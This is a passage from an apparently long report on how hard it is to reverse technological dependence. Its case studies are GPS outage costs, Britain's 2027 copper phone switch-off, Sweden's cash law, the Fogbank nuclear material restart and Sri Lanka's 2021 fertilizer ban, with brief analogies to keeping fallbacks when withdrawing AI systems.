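A separate estimate put the loss from a 24-hour outage at £1.4 billion. Seven times that is about £10 billion, more than the estimate for a week-long outage. The average daily loss is therefore lower over a week than over a single day, whereas in American telecommunications it is higher.

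The update also shows that fallbacks have improved. Wider use of satellite navigation since the first study added £1.2 billion to the loss, but better backup clocks and other protection reduced it by almost exactly the same amount. The loss from road navigation fell by 16%, even though the assumed outage was two days longer, because more drivers had switched to smartphones, which can also find their position from Wi-Fi and phone masts.

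Britain's estimated loss is roughly $1.4 billion a day, more than the American figure, although the US economy is about seven times larger. The gap probably reflects differences in method more than differences between the countries. O'Connor and colleagues covered ten industries but not emergency services, the biggest item in the British total. Flytkjær and Sabri included those services but did not account for the time of year, which can raise the American total by half.

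Both studies also treat failures as more independent of one another than they would be. O'Connor and colleagues calculated the loss to vehicle fleets as if drivers could still phone their dispatchers, although their telecommunications estimate includes a mobile network failure. Their surveying estimate leaves out the cost of delayed building projects and property sales. Flytkjær and Sabri left out military uses and did not estimate the financial losses in the energy sector. They assumed that existing backups would work as planned and accepted what industry experts told them without questioning it. They acknowledge that a severe solar storm, one of the few natural events that could disable every satellite system, might also cut the power supply.

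Some of their choices instead inflate the estimate. Their worst case for a day of jamming at the Port of Dover counts all £334 million of goods that pass through as lost. Most of those goods would presumably just arrive late, and goods such as machine parts would keep at least some of their value.

### A sudden loss and a planned exit

These figures measure the cost of losing satellite navigation without warning, when users have only the fallback they already own. They do not show that a country would be unable to give it up, because with years of notice users could build something better.

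Flytkjær and Sabri value the benefit of satellite navigation to Britain at £13.6 billion a year, or about £260 million a week, compared with the best alternative the country could have built. They put the loss from a sudden outage at £7.6 billion a week, 29 times as much, because they measure it against the alternatives already in place. A planned exit would reduce the weekly loss towards the smaller figure, but might never reach it, since users have built their equipment and habits around the satellites. The country would also have to pay for new masts, clocks and training. In the terms used earlier, a sudden withdrawal might be practically impossible where a gradual one would be costly.

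How much a sector has gained from GPS is also a poor guide to how much it depends on it. By the RTI estimates, GPS has brought American shipping and boating almost no benefit, because Loran and the mariners' own skills would have served nearly as well. Yet the sector would lose $10.4 billion in a month without GPS, because Loran no longer operates. Farmers would lose more from one spring outage than GPS had earned them in twenty years. Phone location services have brought an enormous benefit, but a month without GPS would cause a fairly small loss.

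A total in pounds or dollars also doesn't show whether anyone would be left without a minimum level of service. A billion pounds lost to slower car journeys would be a nuisance to millions of people, but a much smaller loss in ambulance dispatch could kill. An assessment of whether an AI system can still be withdrawn therefore needs the outage cost for each service and the minimum level that service must maintain.

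Outage costs are more useful for deciding how much backup to buy. The 2017 British study put the cost of three eLoran masts at about £50 million over 15 years, or £3.3 million a year, according to RNTF's *$1.32B/day Damage w/o GNSS* (2017). Research cited by Flytkjær and Sabri puts the yearly chance of a solar storm as strong as the one in 1859, the most powerful on record, at 0.7%. If such a storm caused the full £7.6 billion loss, the average cost would be £53 million a year. Flytkjær and Sabri believe that suitable backups could prevent almost half of a week's losses, which would save around £26 million a year. Three masts would not prevent all of those losses on their own, and users would have to buy receivers, but the estimated saving is about eight times the yearly cost of the masts.

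Individual firms still have little reason to pay for protection against losing GPS. London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination* found signs that a company's own potential losses are too small to justify protection against the wider damage. If a phone company's masts fail, for example, the revenue it loses doesn't include the harm to customers who can't call an ambulance.

### What real interference shows

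No worldwide GPS outage has occurred, but local interference is common. Jamming drowns the satellites' faint signals in noise. Spoofing imitates those signals, so a receiver reports a false position or time. *Russia Has Been Jamming GPS from Space Since 2019* (Goward, 2026) describes how Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys traced one powerful source of interference to Russian satellites. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and airline staff, estimated that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day by August 2024, up from 300 at the start of that year.

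Aviation has mostly coped with GPS disruption. London Economics' *Flying blind* (2024) examined disruptions at major US airports, including one in Texas in October 2022, and found that delays, diversions and cancellations stayed close to their usual levels. This supports the British study's low figure for aviation losses, at least for short, local disruptions. Like most outages of AI services, these disruptions ended long before anyone had to rebuild a fallback.

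The airport in Tartu, Estonia, by contrast, had no suitable landing procedure that worked without GPS when interference forced two Finnair flights from Helsinki to turn back on consecutive evenings in April 2024. Finnair suspended the route for about a month while the airport put one in place. The work was quick because the technology was old and familiar. Passengers could reach the city by other routes in the meantime.

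Spoofing can be more dangerous than jamming, because a crew that doesn't notice that its GPS position is false won't fall back on radar, charts and the view from the bridge. In May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah after its reported position had jumped around, and the maritime analysis firm Windward suspected spoofing.

Using several satellite systems helps when only one of them fails. In April 2014, GLONASS broadcast wrong positions for its satellites for several hours. Receivers in Asia that also used GPS and BeiDou could identify GLONASS as the faulty system. In Europe, where only two systems were available, some receivers switched between the two conflicting results and others averaged them. But a jammer can block all of the systems together. Switching AI suppliers has the same weakness when rival models share a flaw.

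How much skill users have kept is harder to establish. In the RTI survey of American surveyors, only 8% thought that a 30-day outage would stop them working altogether, and fewer than 5% said that they didn't know the older methods or would need time to relearn them. Respondents expected jobs to take 69% longer during an outage. Experts interviewed for the same study were more pessimistic and worried that younger surveyors had never learned to work without GPS. The survey may be too optimistic, because the surveyors were judging their own abilities, and the airline pilots who did the same overrated their hand-flying.

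For ordinary drivers, the evidence comes from studies of spatial memory. Dahmani and Bohbot, in *Habitual use of Global Positioning System negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), tested 50 drivers in virtual environments and found that those who had used GPS most were worse at finding their way unaided. When 13 of them were retested three years later, those who had used GPS more since the first test had declined more steeply. Heavy users didn't report having started with a worse sense of direction, which suggests that the habit weakened the skill, but 13 people are too few to confirm this. In an earlier experiment, Javadi and colleagues (2017) scanned the brains of 24 volunteers as they navigated a simulation of Soho in London. Activity in the hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory, rose when volunteers choosing their own way entered a street with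 many onward routes, but it didn't respond to the street layout when they followed instructions. Neither study measured how quickly people would relearn a city if the instructions stopped, which would have to be known to estimate the road losses in a long outage.

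## Switching off the copper telephone network

Loran had few users left to defend it when the American and British governments shut it down. Britain's analogue telephone network, the public switched telephone network (PSTN), is much larger, and its owners are closing it while about a million lines still depend on it. A pair of copper wires runs from each home to a local exchange, where switching equipment connects the call. Phone companies are moving customers to internet-based calls. BT, the former state monopoly, plans to shut its PSTN on 31 January 2027. Its subsidiary Openreach, which maintains the wires, will stop renting out the old lines at the same time.

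### A phone that worked in a blackout

Copper telephone lines carried electricity as well as speech. Batteries at the exchange, usually backed up by a generator, supplied about 50 volts, enough to run a simple corded phone. During a power cut, the phone kept working for as long as the exchange did.

Optical fibre can't carry the current that powers a phone on a copper line. A digital phone plugs into a broadband router, which needs mains electricity, so the phone goes dead in a power cut unless the household has a backup, as Cornwall Council's *Digital phone switchover key information* warns residents. A mobile phone is the obvious substitute, but mobile masts need electricity too. *Connected Nations UK report 2024*, the yearly survey by the telecoms regulator Ofcom, reports that about 20% of mobile sites could run for more than 15 minutes without mains power, and about 5% could last six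 hours. Consumer Scotland (2024) told ministers that the danger was greatest in remote and rural areas, where people rely more on landlines, mobile signals are weaker and power cuts are longer and more frequent.

Telecare users face the greatest risk. They are older and disabled people with a home alarm service: the user presses a pendant, and a unit in the home phones a monitoring centre. Many of these units signal with tones designed for analogue lines. Internet calls can distort the tones, so an alarm may fail even when the power is on. Lift emergency phones, fire alarms, card terminals and door entry systems also use the old lines. Jackson (2026), in *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off*, notes that owners may have forgotten about some of these devices.

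### Nine years of closing down

The companies announced in November 2017 that they would retire the network by the end of 2025, and the government's *UK transition from analogue to digital landlines* still gives that date. They could make this decision themselves because they own the networks. Openreach stopped selling new analogue lines nationwide in September 2023. It is also ending sales of other copper products, one exchange at a time, and had reached its 26th batch of exchanges by October 2026 (Jackson, 2026, *Openreach name next 112 UK areas for copper to full fibre switch*).

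Meanwhile, the old equipment became harder to repair. A minister's letter to a parliamentary committee, *Telecoms Modernisation* (Lloyd, 2026), said that manufacturers no longer made spare parts and that operators were using components from decommissioned equipment. Ofcom blamed the growing number of faults on equipment that was past its intended lifespan and on a shortage of people who knew how to maintain it.

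Most of the protections for customers came after failures. BT paused its switch to digital phones in 2022, after winter storms left some customers without electricity or a phone. In late 2023, telecare alarms failed after providers moved their users to digital lines. That December, ministers persuaded the main companies to stop moving customers against their will unless they could protect vulnerable customers. Ofcom later fined Virgin Media £23.8 million over its treatment of telecare customers during the switch. In May 2024, BT moved the deadline to January 2027, and that November the industry agreed to checks that providers must make before a forced move.

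The latest version, *Telecoms modernisation non voluntary migration checklist*, commits providers to seek data-sharing agreements with local councils and to look for lines that have called an alarm monitoring centre. Providers have to search this way because nobody kept a complete list of who depended on the network. As late as September 2026, Ofcom found that BT's staff could make mistakes when checking whether a customer had telecare, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom secures telecare customer commitments from BT*.

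### What will happen in January 2027

Openreach had about a million lines left to convert in autumn 2026, down from 1.5 million in July (Jackson, 2026, *Openreach detail caveats with retaining broadband when analogue UK phones stop*). Businesses held roughly 300,000 of the remaining lines. At that pace, around half a million would remain at the deadline, and the last customers are usually the hardest to move.

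In an open letter printed in *Telecoms Minister urges UK providers to complete analogue phone switch-off safely* (Jackson, 2026), the minister Ian Murray told company bosses that the industry had migrated more than 96% of 35.2 million landlines. But 35.2 million was the network's peak in 2000, as Lloyd had told the committee. Many of those households presumably just gave up their landlines, so the percentage doesn't measure how many people the companies have moved safely to a digital phone.

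Households that miss the deadline will still have a working line, but the service will be worse and more expensive. Openreach will put lines that haven't moved onto a temporary product called Emergency Voice Access, at a wholesale price of at least £35 a month before tax. Jackson (2026), in *EE UK to launch new Limited Landline Services*, reports that BT's consumer brand EE will probably start moving its remaining phone-only customers to a version of this product on 1 February 2027. They will keep their handsets and numbers but lose voicemail and some other features. EE customers who also have broadband on the line will follow from mid-April. Virgin Media O2 and KCOM, which run their own networks, will close them later in 2027.

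Businesses don't have the same protection and could lose their lines suddenly. On 25 November 2026, Openreach warned that some emergency services and public bodies were still at risk (Jackson, 2026, *Openreach warn UK emergency services and public sector at risk*). These organisations had known about the closure for nine years.

### The case for closing it

Keeping an old system alongside a new one is expensive because much of the cost doesn't fall as users leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old exchanges cost £700 million a year to run however many lines they serve. The cost per line would be £20 a year with 35 million lines and £700 with one million. If the company charges that much, more customers leave and the cost per line rises again. If it spreads the cost over everybody, millions of people pay for a network they don't use. The £35 monthly charge for an emergency line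 can't be used to estimate the real cost, since Openreach set it partly to encourage people to move.

The old network was also failing more often. Operators reported 45% more PSTN incidents to Ofcom in the year to August 2024 than in the year before. BT cited this increase when it urged providers of essential services to leave the network faster, according to Total Telecom's *BT pushes for accelerated withdrawal from outdated copper landline network*. But customers lost 55% fewer hours of PSTN service, because fewer of them were still using it.

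A year later, reports of service failures on all networks had fallen from 1,518 to 616. Ofcom (2026) attributes the fall partly to changes in how some companies classify faults, and partly to PSTN faults affecting too few customers to reach the reporting threshold. The government's *Moving landlines to digital technologies* (2025) counts more than 2,600 major PSTN incidents in 2024/25. The fall in Ofcom's total therefore doesn't necessarily mean the old network became more reliable. Similarly, if the old rules engine at the bank described earlier screened only one payment in a thousand, hardly anyone would complain, however badly it worked. Faults per line, or per payment, would be a better measure of reliability.

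A neglected fallback can also give false comfort. Many households had lost their protection against blackouts long before the copper switch-off began, because they had bought cordless phones whose base stations need mains power. BT's emergency call service had a similar weakness. When it broke down in June 2023, nearly 14,000 attempts to call 999 failed, and Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million for lacking properly tested procedures and an adequate backup system. Vulnerable customers may be safer if a phone company retires a decaying system and gives each of them a working battery than if it keeps the old system without maintaining it.

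These are good reasons to replace the PSTN, but the replacement may not do everything the old network did. In Ofcom's 2024 figures, which cover fixed and mobile networks together, hardware failures caused more than half of the reported incidents but only 30% of the customer hours lost. The five largest outages, all caused by faulty changes to software or equipment, accounted for 62% of those hours. Modern networks may fail less often than the PSTN did in its last years, but one faulty change can cut off many people at once. Analysys Mason (2026), a telecoms consultancy, adds that governments had often subsidised or required the resilience of older networks, and that a competitive market won't necessarily provide it on its own.

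### The point of no return

Going back became harder in several steps, some of which are still to come.

| Step | Timing in Britain | What it would take to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Companies stop investing in the network | Closure announced in 2017 | A new budget |
| Openreach stops selling new lines | September 2023 | A change of policy, and customers willing to return |
| Manufacturers stop making parts | By May 2025 at the latest | A new production line or a compatible substitute |
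| Experienced engineers leave | Gradual | Retraining, while someone can still teach |
| Openreach closes exchanges and removes cable | Under way, with thousands of closures to come | New buildings, backup power and wires to each home |
| Mobile operators reuse radio spectrum | 3G by early 2026, 2G between 2029 and 2033 | Taking frequencies back from newer services |

The companies could have reversed the earlier steps by themselves, but not the loss of the parts supply. After that, the network could only shrink. Suppose that 1,000 exchanges each need ten replacement circuit cards a year, and that dismantling an exchange yields 500 usable cards. Closing 20 exchanges would supply the 10,000 cards the whole network needs that year. Operators could keep a shrinking network running for a long time this way, but they couldn't use this method to reopen the exchanges they had stripped. This is an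 example of hysteresis, since restoring millions of lines would require a factory to make new parts, while second-hand parts are enough to keep existing lines in service.

The companies probably lost the ability to restore the original network nationwide when production of its parts ended, well before the official closing date. They could still postpone the closure, as they did in 2024. Strong evidence that they could no longer undo the migration would be that they tried to buy new equipment and no manufacturer offered a price and delivery date they could accept. If their stock of spares was falling even as exchanges closed, they were also losing the ability to keep the remaining network running.

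Telecare users need a phone that works in a power cut, and it is still possible to provide one without the 1980s switching equipment. Some companies offer customers without broadband an interim landline, until 2030 at the latest, which connects their existing phone over the existing copper to newer equipment at the exchange. That option ends in each area when Openreach removes the copper or gives up the exchange that powers the line. To check whether the option remains, investigators could count the homes that still have an unbroken pair of wires and the exchanges that still have working batteries. Timing the reconnection of one town would be a better test than either count.

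Even after that, batteries in homes and at mobile masts could restore most of the protection, so the loss of protection may never become irreversible, only more expensive to reverse. The substitutes also need monitoring, because some telecare devices use the 2G mobile network, which is itself due to close between 2029 and 2033, and their owners will have to move again.

An organisation that replaces older software with AI can go through similar steps within a few months, and outsiders may not notice. The British closure took nine years under public scrutiny, and companies were still searching for forgotten users at the end.

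### Sweden's defence of cash

Sweden let its cash system run down for years and then decided to keep it. In surveys by the Riksbank, the central bank, the share of people who had paid for their latest purchase in cash fell from 39% in 2010 to 13% in 2018. Shops that took little cash had less reason to accept it, banks closed cash counters that few people used, and each made it easier for the other to stop handling cash.

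The Riksbank warned that people without cards or smartphones would find it hard to pay, and that Sweden would be vulnerable if electronic payments failed. Parliament passed a law in 2019 requiring the largest banks to provide places across the country to withdraw cash and deposit takings, and it took effect in 2021. But cash is of little use if shops refuse it. In December 2024, a government inquiry proposed that some businesses and public bodies should have to accept cash, and the Riksbank has argued that the requirement should cover essentials such as food and medicine.

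Sweden acted late, but it still had notes, cash machines and people who knew how to use them. The habit of paying in cash has not returned, and only about one purchase in ten was in cash in the years after the law took effect. Banks, and through them their customers, now pay to keep a nationwide cash service as a fallback, though it handles a small minority of payments. The cost per payment would have been lower in 2010, when the machines were busier.

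## Nuclear weapons and knowledge lost through disuse

Sweden could rescue its cash system because plenty of people still knew how to run it. A state that stops making something for twenty years may still have the money and the drawings but nobody who can do the work. This happened even to the United States, with a part for its nuclear warheads. Much of the knowledge needed for such work is tacit, and the classic evidence on how tacit knowledge spreads concerns a laboratory laser.

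### Learning to build a laser

In 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The equipment was fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed seven British laboratories that were trying to make one. A considerable literature soon appeared, and several people tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but Collins met nobody who had succeeded that way. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or phoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone from one.

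Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The wire from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance, which slows a sudden surge of current. The circuit diagram showed the connection but not its length. People working from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers failed. People who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

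Often the experts didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of its laser electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A second laboratory found that precision impossible to achieve. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape, a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Some of the missing knowledge could have been written down. Laboratories withheld details from competitors, and the length of a wire is easy to record once someone has noticed that it matters. The definition of tacit knowledge in Collins (2001) covers knowledge that people have not put into words or diagrams as well as knowledge that they cannot. An organisation that wants to keep a fallback can record some of its experts' unwritten knowledge while they are still around, but it can preserve the rest only by having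 people practise and teach it.

### What weapons designers couldn't write down

MacKenzie (1996) applies this idea to nuclear weapons in a chapter of *Knowing Machines* that he and Graham Spinardi first published as an article in 1995. They interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos, which built the first atomic bombs, and its American rival, Livermore.

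The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but said these still left out important physics. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured explosive power. Deciding which parts of a program to trust took judgement, which they had learned by working beside older designers and seeing their predictions tested. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put all of this into a classified textbook and found it couldn't be done. Another estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty.

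Manufacturing also relied on judgement. For one warhead, workers decided by eye when a metal surface was clean enough to bond, because none of the instruments they tried worked as well.

Many of these designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to stress that computers couldn't replace experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but point out that laboratory staff who favoured a ban didn't deny the importance of judgement, and the laboratories' computer specialists didn't either, though they might have been expected to defend their programs.

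### Copying the first bomb

If good instructions were enough to build a nuclear bomb, countries that had them should have built one much faster than the first country did. MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled approximate dates for each programme.

| Country | Programme began | First explosion or weapon | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
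| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 |

The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviets set out to copy it. When the chief designer, Yuli Khariton, requested 70 people, officials asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number, and later said his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

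Britain tried to copy the same bomb with the help of more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos and wrote a manual from memory. A 1944 plan for a British atomic research establishment, covering reactors and weapons, had assumed fewer than 400 staff. By 1952, the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon.

These dates are only weak evidence about tacit knowledge. The programmes had very different budgets and had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium, so the table can't show how long the design work took. Britain had far more direct experience than the Soviet Union but took a year longer.

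Livermore didn't have to produce its own nuclear material and could read Los Alamos's files, but it had no successful test until March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. However, it had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos's designs, and other countries' first tests all seem to have worked. Hydrogen bombs fit the argument less well. The United States took seven years to move from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb, and three of the four countries that followed took less time.

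### What uninvention means

MacKenzie and Spinardi used "uninvention" to mean that the tacit knowledge behind nuclear weapons might die out with the people who had it if every country stopped designing and making the weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations. The world would still remember nuclear weapons, and later designers could still build a bomb, but they would have to reinvent much of it, even with the original documents. This would take time and a large staff, which would give other countries a chance to notice. Losing know-how would therefore help disarmament last, although the same kind of loss threatens a bank's fallback.

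MacKenzie and Spinardi add that the loss of knowledge alone is too weak a barrier. Countries would also have to control plutonium and enriched uranium, and be persuaded that they were safer without the bomb. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly describes how a country "unmakes" its weapons complex by dismantling its institutions and materials as well as its skills.

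Uninvention could also happen by accident. In 1958, the United States began a three-year pause in nuclear testing. Some senior designers left the laboratories, and the remaining staff came to trust their computer programs more, without new tests to check them against. A later test showed that the staff had severely underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. Like the airline pilots who overrated their hand-flying, they had become more confident without the practice that would have exposed their mistakes.

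### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried on submarine-launched missiles. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, decided to make more to refurbish the W76.

By then, NNSA no longer knew how. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. The production plant had been shut and dismantled, leaving only a small pilot plant.

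NNSA recognised the risk and planned for it. It would open a new plant by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile, staff would practise in the pilot plant and consider a substitute material. All three parts of the plan went wrong:

- The new plant opened about a year late. The construction schedule was unrealistic, and NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. Y-12 hadn't built a new manufacturing plant in 30 years, so it was out of practice at that too.
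- NNSA moved the pilot plant's funding to other warheads after 2003. It restored some in 2004, but staff did less work there than planned.
- NNSA dropped the substitute, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having done so before. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned that this kind of assumption was often wrong.

In March 2007, NNSA found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

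Los Alamos explained the cause in a 2009 article, which TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new material was purer than the original and lacked an impurity that the warhead needed. Engineers changed the process to put the impurity back and got the result certified in 2008.

The old process supplied the impurity automatically, and the original workers apparently never realised that it mattered, so they had no reason to record it or teach anyone about it. A veteran might have noticed that the new batches were different, but probably couldn't have said what was missing. An organisation that replaces a working process can lose something important that nobody knew about, even if it keeps its experts and files.

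GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million of this on fixing production, $23 million on reviving the substitute and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant in Texas ready while it waited. The new Fogbank plant itself cost $50 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank*. The country was never without its warheads because the Navy kept the old ones in service by replacing ageing parts, but a bank with two days to restore its payments couldn't have waited for a fix like this.

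### Measuring how much has gone

Fogbank suggests several things that an organisation could measure to find out whether it can still restart something.

| Measure | Fogbank |
|---|---|
| Time since last production | About 11 years at the decision to restart, 19 at success |
| People who had done the work | Almost none still on the staff |
| Records | Few |
| Equipment | Main plant dismantled, pilot plant kept |
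| Restart time | About 8 years from the decision, or 2½ from the opening of the new plant |
| Restart cost | $50 million for the plant, plus $69 million in overruns |

The first figure is based on TWZ's report that production ended with the last W76 in 1989, although GAO says the plant stopped operating in the 1990s.

Time since last production is the easiest measure to track and can give an early warning. In 2020, a GAO official told Congress that future warheads would need explosives that NNSA hadn't made at scale since 1993. The count of practitioners should include retired staff who could come back to teach, a group that shrinks every year. How fast new experts are trained also matters.

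Records are harder to judge, because a large archive can still lack the one fact that matters. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes the hundreds of boxes of notebooks, welding procedures and drawings left by Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made most of the plutonium cores in American warheads. That is a much better position than Fogbank's, but the way to test such an archive is to give it to people who have never done the work and see whether what they make functions. A small trial like this also gives the best estimate of restart time and cost, which an organisation otherwise learns only when it has to restart.

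### How much can be rebuilt

Fogbank can also be read as reassuring, since production did restart. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA said that the new material was at least as good as the original. The campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico concluded in *Curating the Stockpile* that NNSA had only needed to give the job some emphasis. The Center argued that poor planning and management contributed at least as much to the trouble as the lack of trained staff.

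The dates support the criticism of NNSA's management. The plant opened about a year late, and the warhead was a year late. Relearning the process then took about two and a half years, not much longer than the two years NNSA had allowed, so bad management explains most of the missed deadline. But even a well-run restart would have needed about two years for relearning, which would have been unnecessary if the plant had never closed.

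People rebuilding something also know that it can be done. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this helped every country after the United States. Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced the Soviet government that a bomb was worth an all-out effort, and published American accounts showed which materials to concentrate on. Later builders could also recruit people with related skills from civil nuclear power and conventional explosives. An organisation returning to work it used to do also knows that the work is possible. The Fogbank team, for example, never doubted that the material could be made. But such an organisation may still struggle to find out which detail it has got wrong.

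Better computers can replace some lost know-how. In 2000, Los Alamos's simulations weren't good enough to show that a substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank. By 2007, they had improved enough for NNSA to invest in a substitute, which gave it a way to manage without the old process.

Iraq's nuclear programme shows the limits of buying technology. Iraq acquired weapons-related software, specialised furnaces and high-speed cameras, but it still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991, about fifteen years into the programme. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this largely to a shortage of skilled people, though Israel had also bombed the reactor that was probably meant to supply Iraq's plutonium.

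Los Alamos National Laboratory is still working on how to preserve what its staff know, and it devotes much of an issue of its national security magazine to the subject (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). The laboratory also describes an earlier project in which the scientist Mark Chadwick and his colleagues wrote 46 papers on new research into the Manhattan Project's experiments.

AI could plausibly help with this kind of work by searching old archives, interviewing experts before they retire or suggesting which experiments to try first. It couldn't have found Fogbank's impurity in records that never mentioned it, though it might have helped engineers work out sooner why the new batches were failing. An organisation that stores its know-how in an AI system also needs a copy that people can use without AI. Otherwise, if a flaw forces the organisation to withdraw the system, it could lose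 its instructions for working without AI.

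## Synthetic fertilizer and Sri Lanka's 2021 ban

The United States struggled to make Fogbank again because almost everyone who knew how had left. By contrast, many people still know how to farm without synthetic fertilizer, using manure, compost and crop rotation, but the world has far more people to feed than when everyone farmed that way. Sri Lanka tried to return to these methods almost overnight in 2021 and gave up after seven months.

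### Nitrogen from the air

Crops need nitrogen to make protein. Air is 78% nitrogen, but the nitrogen atoms are bonded in pairs that plants can't split. Some bacteria can, including species that live in the roots of legumes such as beans and clover. Farmers once relied on legumes and manure for nitrogen, and later also on natural deposits such as Peruvian guano and Chilean saltpetre.

In 1908, the German chemist Fritz Haber filed a patent on a way to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, and Carl Bosch later developed it on an industrial scale. A modern plant typically gets the hydrogen from natural gas, mixes it with nitrogen from the air and passes both over an iron catalyst:

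N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

The iron and a high temperature speed up the reaction. High pressure increases the yield of ammonia, because the reaction turns four molecules of gas into two. Factories then turn most of the ammonia into fertilizers such as urea.

*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (Erisman et al., 2008) reports that a hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 in 2008, and attributes the increase mainly to synthetic nitrogen fertilizer. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed* notes that better crop varieties, irrigation and machinery also raised yields.

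### How many people depend on it

Erisman and colleagues estimated that synthetic nitrogen fed 48% of the world's population in 2008. The scientist Vaclav Smil had earlier put the share at about 40% for the end of the twentieth century. Any such estimate requires a guess at how much food farms would have grown without the fertilizer. Erisman and colleagues assumed that other improvements would have raised productivity by 20% between 1950 and 2000. Applying that 20% to their figures per hectare comes close to their result:

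people fed per hectare without synthetic nitrogen = 1.9 × 1.2 ≈ 2.3

share of people who depend on it = 1 − (2.3 ÷ 4.3) ≈ 47%

The assumed 20% matters a great deal. If other improvements had raised productivity by 50%, the same sum would give 34%.

Later figures partly repeat the old estimate. Our World in Data assumes the share has stayed at 48% since 2008, so its count of people has risen only because the population has grown. It cites one newer estimate, by Rosa and Gabrielli, of 3.8 billion people in 2019, which is also about half the population.

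These estimates take diets, waste and farming methods as given, so they don't measure how many people would starve without synthetic fertilizer. In 2005, the world's farms used about 100 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen, but people consumed only 17 million tonnes of nitrogen in crops, dairy products and meat. Much of the rest escaped into air and water. Producing meat takes more nitrogen than producing plant food because animals eat far more protein than they yield. If people ate less meat and wasted less food, and farmers grew more legumes and used manure more carefully, farms could feed more people without synthetic nitrogen than the estimates imply. Manure would help less than it seems, though, because some of its nitrogen came from synthetic fertilizer used on feed crops. These changes would take years, so the estimates are a better guide to a sudden loss of fertilizer than to a planned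 phase-out.

### An overnight ban

Sri Lanka's 2007 agricultural policy called for gradual cuts in chemical fertilizer, and as late as September 2020 the agriculture minister was talking about raising the use of organic fertilizer by up to 30% within three years. On 22 April 2021, however, President Gotabaya Rajapaksa announced a ban on importing chemical fertilizers and pesticides. The ban took legal effect on 6 May, according to *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution* (Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues, 2025). Sri Lanka imported more than 95% of its fertilizer, so farmers had almost no other source.

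The government said the ban was meant to protect public health, particularly from a kidney disease of unknown cause. Drechsel and colleagues reviewed the research and found nothing that justified a nationwide ban. Weerahewa, Senaratne and Babu (2021), in *Reforming Fertilizer Import Policies for Sustainable Intensification of Agricultural Systems*, identified saving foreign currency as the main motive. In August 2021, before the main rice season began, they warned that the ban would very likely cut yields and export earnings and raise the food import bill.

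Farmers expected trouble too. The think tank Verité Research surveyed 1,042 of them by phone in July 2021. S&P Global (2022) reports that they broadly supported a move to organic fertilizer but wanted more time and expected much smaller harvests.

Fertilizer imports fell by more than 99% within four months, as Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes (2026) found in *When an entire country loses access to fertiliser*. Organic fertilizer fell far short of replacing them. In a survey that Drechsel and colleagues cite, the share of rice farmers using some organic fertilizer rose from 13% to 89%, but 95% of those who started making compost made less than the suggested minimum of five tonnes per hectare. A farmer needs more than two tonnes of good compost to match the nitrogen in 100 kilograms of urea. The authorities turned away a large order of seaweed fertilizer from China over worries about microbes.

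The government lifted the ban on 24 November 2021, after reports of falling harvests and strong pressure from plantation owners. This did little for farmers at first, because neither the state nor private importers had enough foreign currency to guarantee payment to suppliers. Fertilizer supplies improved only slowly in 2023, after the International Monetary Fund approved a $3 billion loan.

### The damage to rice and tea

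Official statistics show that rice yields fell by 36% in the main 2021/22 season (September to March). Ghose and colleagues put the fall at about 25% after accounting for weather. In a later survey, farmers reported a fall of 53% (Sri Lanka's Ministry of Agriculture, *Research reveals that paddy yield per acre declined by 53%*, 2023). That survey took place up to a year after the harvest, and farmers angry about the ban may have remembered the fall as larger than it was.

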